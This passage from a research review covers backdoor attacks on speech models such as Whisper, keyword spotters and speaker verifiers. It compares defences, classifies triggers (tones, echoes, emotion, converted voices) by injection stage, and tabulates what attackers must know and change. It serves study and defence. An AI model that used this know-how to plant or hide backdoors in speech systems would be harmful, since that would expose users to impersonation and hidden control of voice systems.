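where $L_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With clean speech equal to 5% of the training set, the method gave these results on ten-word keyword spotting:

| Trigger | Network | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | ResNet | 100% → 0.21% | 93.68% → 90.50% |
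| JingleBack | ResNet | 97.42% → 15.99% | 92.84% → 89.98% |
| FlowMur | ResNet | 62.59% → 20.10% | 93.85% → 91.30% |
| PBSM | KWT | 92.20% → 17.30% | 91.47% → 84.41% |
| Converted voice (VSVC) | KWT | 99.83% → 15.90% | 91.16% → 84.11% |
| PBSM | EAT | 100% → 2.92% | 95.60% → 94.94% |
| Converted voice (VSVC) | EAT | 99.08% → 2.79% | 95.36% → 95.33% |

The network mattered as much as the trigger. PBSM and VSVC almost stopped working on EAT but kept some effect on KWT, and JingleBack still succeeded 48.32% of the time on a small convolutional network. Ordinary fine-tuning did much worse on ResNet, where the ultrasonic backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time and JingleBack 72.19%. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, also cut several success rates, but it reduced ResNet's average clean accuracy to 31.62%. The gradient method did better with twice as much clean speech, reducing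 JingleBack's success rate on ResNet to 5.26% with a clean accuracy of 92.87%.

The repair was least effective against FlowMur. On a 30-word task, FlowMur's success rate on ResNet was 41.31% before the repair and 42.40% after it, although the same repair cut the rate to 2.72% on an LSTM. If FlowMur's trigger sound works partly as an adversarial example, removing the backdoor wouldn't stop that part of the attack.

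Ordinary fine-tuning removed the speaker-activated backdoor from Whisper, but it hardly changed GDBack's success rate when Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 passes on 5% of the clean data. Pruning weakened GDBack only when it also reduced accuracy.

Another defence tested was Neural Cleanse, which checks whether a model has a backdoor before anyone repairs it. It reconstructs a trigger for each speaker and looks for one that stands out from the others. The real target had an anomaly score of 1.71, below the usual alarm threshold of 2, and several speakers who were not targets scored about as high or higher.

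Wen and colleagues describe a speaker-recognition defence by Zhu and colleagues that combines speech enhancement with weight pruning.

### Matching defences to attacks

| Defence | What the defender needs | Where the attacker may have planted the backdoor | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The training data | Training data | Quiet claps, whistles, PBSM | Loud claps |
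| Cleaning audio | The incoming audio | Training data or model | Noise in audio language models, a 6 kHz tone | Speaking rate, phase changes, most emotion triggers |
| Detecting triggered inputs | Queries to the model and some clean speech | Training data or model | Added tones, everyday sounds | PBSM, JingleBack, room echoes |
| Repairing the model | The weights and some clean speech, or a clean copy of the model | Training data or model | Ultrasonic tones, converted voices on EAT | Phase changes, FlowMur on ResNet |

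The experiments behind this table all used poisoned training data. The model column is therefore mostly an inference from the fact that a defence applied to the finished system doesn't depend on how the backdoor got there. Some direct evidence supports it. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which low-pass filtering and resampling neutralised the trigger of *TrojanModel*, which modifies a speech recogniser directly. The fine-tuning tests by Krčo and colleagues also started from a model whose training the attacker had controlled.

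A company that downloads a trained model usually can't filter the training data because it doesn't have that data. It can filter its own fine-tuning data, but this won't remove a backdoor already in the weights. A company that uses a model through an online service can't filter the training data or repair the weights, so it has to rely on cleaning or checking the audio.

Enrolment attacks need different defences because they leave the model untouched. The most direct defence is to clean or check the enrolment recording before the system stores a template. The tone search by Mohammadi and colleagues might help against Tuner, which leaves a few pure tones in the recording, but it would need to cover the right frequencies. STEP could also examine login attempts, since it needs only an accept or reject decision. Neither paper reports tests against enrolment attacks.

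How well a defence works against speaker-based triggers depends heavily on which property of the voice the attacker used. STEP detected emotion triggers well in speaker identification, but voice activity detection left them mostly intact in two of the three audio language models. Anonymisation weakened the natural-voice backdoor of Krčo and colleagues until the attackers trained on anonymised clips.

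None of these experiments includes linguistic triggers. STEP might well miss a spoken trigger word, because the word would survive mild distortion and disappear under other speech just as ordinary words do. In a cascade, the company could check the transcript instead. Wang and colleagues mention ONION, a defence for text models that removes suspicious words before the model processes them. ONION might also delete unusual names and the recogniser's mistakes, so the company would have to measure how many genuine requests it spoiled.

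## Where do the categories break down, and how are borderline attacks placed?

Researchers have proposed several ways to group voice backdoors, so the same attack can fall into different groups. For example, Xiong and colleagues group a room's echo with added sounds and environmental cues, while Krčo and colleagues group it with natural properties of speech. These schemes also include useful distinctions that a classification by trigger, injection stage and attacker access leaves out.

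### Distinctions in other schemes

The 2024 survey by Yan and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* classifies attacks from several perspectives. According to Wen and colleagues, one of these is the target system. The target system matters because a trigger that works on one kind can fail on another. A single tone is enough to attack a keyword spotter, but Zhai and colleagues needed a different tone for each cluster of voices to attack speaker verification. These attacks share a trigger type and an injection stage, so only the task explains the difference.

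GDBack doesn't fit well into the split that Lan and colleagues draw between one trigger for all recordings and one for each. Xiong and colleagues pass every clip through the same filter, defined by three numbers, yet the filter changes each waveform differently because the result depends on the speech. A more exact split would have three groups:

$$x+\delta, \qquad S(x), \qquad S_x(x).$$

The symbol $\delta$ stands for a fixed sound, such as a tone, and $S$ for a fixed operation, such as GDBack's filter. $S_x$ is an operation the attacker works out separately for each clip, as in the aliasing backdoor. The objection that the attacker needs the recording in advance clearly applies only to $S_x$. An attacker could speak into a device that applies a fixed filter and plays the result almost at once. Even voice conversion may not need a finished recording, since Kamel and colleagues note that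 modern voice-cloning tools can run in real time.

In their Pmeta-TLA paper, Huang and colleagues divide triggers into perturbations, which disturb the signal, and changes to a component of speech, such as pitch, timbre or rhythm. The split is meant to predict how a defender could find the poisoned clips. Software that rates sound quality should catch perturbations, while a pitch tracker or a speaker verification model should catch changed components.

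This boundary is hard to apply to attacks that change pitch. Huang and colleagues class JingleBack as a perturbation, although one of its six styles only raises the pitch by ten semitones. They class PBSM as a component change, although it adds a high tone as well as raising the pitch. The prediction also fails for PBSM, which the automatic quality predictor used by Xiong and colleagues rated very badly. The prediction holds better for changes of speed. In *Speed Master*, Ye and colleagues report that a quality-rating program gave scores above 3 to 925 clean clips, 886 slowed at constant pitch and 845 slowed with the pitch falling too.

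*Hidden in the Noise* separates additive triggers from modifications of the speech. Lin and colleagues count accent, speed and volume as modifications but emotion as additive, like noise, and they write the emotion trigger as a quiet signal added to the clip. However, any change at all can be written as a sum:

$$x' = x + (x'-x).$$

Calling a trigger additive is informative only if the added part doesn't depend on the speech, and an angry voice changes the speech itself. The paper's defence results also suggest that emotion belongs in the other group. On two of the three models, voice activity detection removed the noise backdoors but left emotion triggers about as effective as speaking-rate triggers. Moving emotion to that group would make the split a fairly good guide to whether a defender can cut the trigger out.

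Krčo and colleagues draw attention to who activates the backdoor. They say that earlier attacks based on properties of speech require the attacker to convert an utterance at the time of use. This is true of attacks that use converted voices, but TrojanRoom only needs somebody to speak in the right room, and a person can sound sad without software. In Krčo and colleagues' own attack, the victim activates the backdoor instead of the attacker.

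Some general schemes have no category for enrolment. Kamel and colleagues divide attacks on voice authentication into those on the training phase and those on the system in use. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of attacks on image models, lists poisoned datasets, modified models and injection at inference time. A voice template is stored at enrolment, after training and before use, so an attack on it falls between these stages. FenceSitter is one example because its trigger, according to *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), is present only in the enrolled speech.

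### A rule for placing an attack

Three steps are enough to place most attacks:

1. Write instructions for turning a clean input into a triggered one. If they have to mention particular words, languages or speech sounds, the trigger is linguistic. If they have to mention a person, a voice or a manner of speaking, it is speaker-based. If they mention none of these, it is acoustic.
2. Find what the attacker hands over or leaves behind. An altered dataset means the injection stage is training data. A finished model, or part of one, means the stage is the model, even if the attacker used poisoned data to make it. An altered voice template means the stage is enrolment.
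3. List what the attacker must know, what they must change, and who has to do what when the system is in use.

A trigger's category doesn't depend on the tool that makes it. Software can both convert and filter a voice, but conversion requires specifying a target voice, while filtering requires only numerical settings.

The second step can put two versions of one attack in different categories. The voice and emotion triggers of Yao and colleagues belong under training data when the victim trains normally, but under the model when the attacker balances the gradients.

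The rule's main weakness is that the instructions describe what the attacker did, but the model may have learned something else. In *Fake the Real*, for example, the trigger speaker's real voice never activated the speaker recognition backdoor. Such an attack stays under speaker-based triggers, but anyone assessing it should test real and processed speech separately.

### Borderline cases

**Accent.** *Hidden in the Noise* defines an accent by how a person pronounces phonemes and by the rhythm and melody of their speech. An accent trigger is speaker-based, even though the pronunciation part looks linguistic, because the instructions would be "say this with a French accent", which describes a manner of speaking and leaves the words alone. If the attacker only replaced every "th" with "s", the instructions would specify speech sounds and the trigger would be linguistic. A model trained on a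 whole accent might still rely on one such sound. Researchers could test this by restoring the "th" in accented clips and checking whether the backdoor still activates.

**Speaking rate.** A trigger made by slowing a recording to 80% of its speed is acoustic, because a number is enough to specify the change. If an attacker instead trained the model on people deliberately speaking slowly, the trigger would be speaker-based, because the instructions for producing it would describe a manner of speaking. The two triggers could differ in practice, since people don't slow every sound equally.

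Speed can also include a second trigger. Ye and colleagues use a rate of 0.8 by default. In the version that lets the pitch change, every frequency is multiplied by 0.8, which lowers the voice by

$$12\log_2(1/0.8) \approx 3.9 \text{ semitones}.$$

A shift that large could probably work as a trigger by itself. Ye and colleagues poisoned less of the data for this version than for the constant-pitch one, which would fit with the pitch change helping, though they didn't test this. The trigger is acoustic either way, but a defence that corrects only the speed might leave the pitch shift in place.

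**Emotion.** An emotional trigger is speaker-based whether a person or a program produces it, because the instruction for making it is "say this angrily" or "convert this to match an angry recording". Recordings of real conversations would blur the boundary, because angry people also choose different words. A model trained on call-centre complaints might learn the word "unacceptable" as the trigger instead of the tone. Asking people to read neutral sentences angrily would separate the effect of tone from that of word choice.

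**Room echo.** A room's echo is an acoustic trigger because it doesn't depend on who is speaking or what they say. Researchers group it in different ways because it comes from the surroundings, like the sound of rain, but alters the speech, like a filter. TrojanRoom's echo is meant to work only with one class of input. If that class is a word, the backdoor is meant to activate only when someone says that word in that room. The attacker changes only the echo, so the trigger is still acoustic, but it has a linguistic condition. If the class is a group of speakers, the condition is speaker-based.

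The triggers used by Zhai and colleagues are acoustic because they are specified only by frequency, volume and position, although the paper's abstract calls them "pre-defined utterances", which suggests spoken phrases. The method section describes each trigger as low-volume "one-hot-spectrum noise", meaning sound with all its energy at one frequency. By default, it is 45 dB below the loudest part of the speech, or about a thirty-thousandth of its power. "Utterance" probably refers to the clip that the attacker submits, since researchers often use the word for any speech recording. Each tone is matched to a cluster of similar voices, which determines whose account the attacker can enter, but the attacker doesn't have to imitate those voices.

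CuckooAttack counts as acoustic because, according to Huang and colleagues, it uses templates of natural sounds and a method for selecting the most effective ones. The description by Wang and colleagues mentions a phoneme-level dataset and leaves open whether the trigger is linguistic.

### Thirteen attacks in one table

The last column records who activates the backdoor, which the three dimensions alone don't show clearly.

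| Attack | Trigger | Injection stage | Must know | Must change | Who activates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sounds (Xin and colleagues) | Acoustic: rain, a whistle or a bird call | Training data | Nothing about the model | Some clips, usually with labels | Someone who plays the sound, or the surroundings |
| One tone per cluster (Zhai and colleagues) | Acoustic: pure tones | Training data | The training speakers' voices | Clips, not labels | The attacker, playing each tone in turn |
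| TrojanRoom | Acoustic: a room's echo, with a condition on the word or speaker | Training data | The room's size and materials, and the device's position | Clips and labels | Someone who speaks in the room |
| *Speed Master* (Ye and colleagues) | Acoustic: playback speed | Training data | Nothing about the model | Some clips and their labels | The attacker, playing altered speech |
| Position-independent trigger (Shi and colleagues) | Acoustic: a short sound | Model | The whole model | The training data and process | The attacker, playing the sound during speech |
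| Tuner | Acoustic: a few pure tones | Enrolment | The victim's voice and the system's similarity scores | The sound during enrolment | The attacker, playing the trigger |
| Phoneme substitution (Xiong, Xing and Wen) | Linguistic: replaced consonants | Probably training data | Which sounds to replace | Clips, probably with labels | The attacker, playing edited speech |
| Existing phonemes (Xiao and colleagues) | Linguistic: sounds already in the speech | Model | Which sounds each clip contains | The training process | Anyone who says those sounds |
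| VSVC | Speaker-based: a converted voice | Training data | A sample of the trigger voice | Some clips, usually with labels | The attacker, playing converted speech |
| *EmoBack* | Speaker-based: emotion | Training data | Which clips express the emotion | Labels, and which clips remain | Anyone who speaks with that emotion |
| MasterKey | Speaker-based: an artificial average voice | Training data | A surrogate speaker model | Clips under the training speakers' names | The attacker, playing the voice |
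| Speaker-activated backdoor (Krčo and colleagues) | Speaker-based: the target's natural voice | Model | The target's voice | The fine-tuning process | The target, by talking |
| Mixed enrolment (described by Kamel and colleagues) | Speaker-based: the attacker's voice | Training data and enrolment | Which identity to attack | Training labels and enrolment samples | The attacker, by talking |

The mixed-enrolment attack is the least certain entry. It dates from 2023 and targets the speaker model DeepSpeaker. The attacker changes labels in 10% of the training data, then supplies half of the recordings the system uses to make the victim's template. It succeeded up to 90% of the time. Kamel and colleagues list it as targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, presumably because it adds no special sound. But if a natural voice can be a trigger, the attacker's voice is one here, because the system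 accepts it as the victim's and otherwise behaves normally.

### Empty and sparse combinations

Three trigger types and three injection stages make nine combinations. The table lists at least one attack for eight of them, though several have only one.

The missing combination is a linguistic trigger at enrolment, and for most speaker verifiers it is close to impossible. Suppose an embedding of length one consists of a voice part $v$ and a word part $w$, also of length one and at right angles:

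$$e = \sqrt{1-s}\,v + \sqrt{s}\,w.$$

The number $s$ is the share of the embedding's squared length that comes from the words. If two people with unrelated voices say the same word, their embeddings have a similarity of exactly $s$. To pass the threshold of 0.688 used for one model in the Tuner paper, the words would have to supply more than two-thirds of the squared length. Developers train these networks to recognise people whatever they say, so the real share should be far smaller. Some systems require a fixed passphrase, but they also check the voice, so the right words wouldn't be enough. A device that lets its owner record a custom wake word might be easier to attack in this way, though wake-word detection isn't speaker verification.

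Planting a speaker-based trigger at enrolment is possible but usually impractical. The mixed-enrolment attack assumed ten enrolment samples, but Kamel and colleagues say real systems usually take one to three. With only one sample, the attacker would have to replace the victim's voice, which would lock the victim out, or speak in the same recording, which the victim would probably notice. An insider who could edit stored recordings could add a voice without the victim noticing, but might find it easier to create a new account.

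An acoustic attack at enrolment also looks impractical without any recording of the victim, because the trigger has to resemble the victim's voice to some extent.

By definition, someone with no access to a model cannot attack its weights. An outsider can still influence the weights through poisoned data, but that is a training-data attack under the second step of the rule.

Few studies have examined linguistic triggers in training data, though nothing obvious makes them difficult. The only example in the table replaces phonemes. For a keyword spotter, a trigger word is one more keyword to learn, and researchers may have thought this too easy to be worth publishing. Measuring how often similar-sounding words activate the backdoor would still be useful, because that would determine whether users noticed it.

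A target's natural voice is another trigger that researchers haven't tested with poisoned data alone. Krčo and colleagues controlled fine-tuning, but a fixed phrase didn't need their special first phase, so poisoned data might be enough. However, they repeated the target's 20 minutes of speech 12 times to make four hours, and mixed it with only 3,920 correctly transcribed clips. A contributor to a large public collection couldn't set that proportion. A small company that fine-tunes a recogniser on purchased recordings would be more exposed, especially if one supplier provided most of them.
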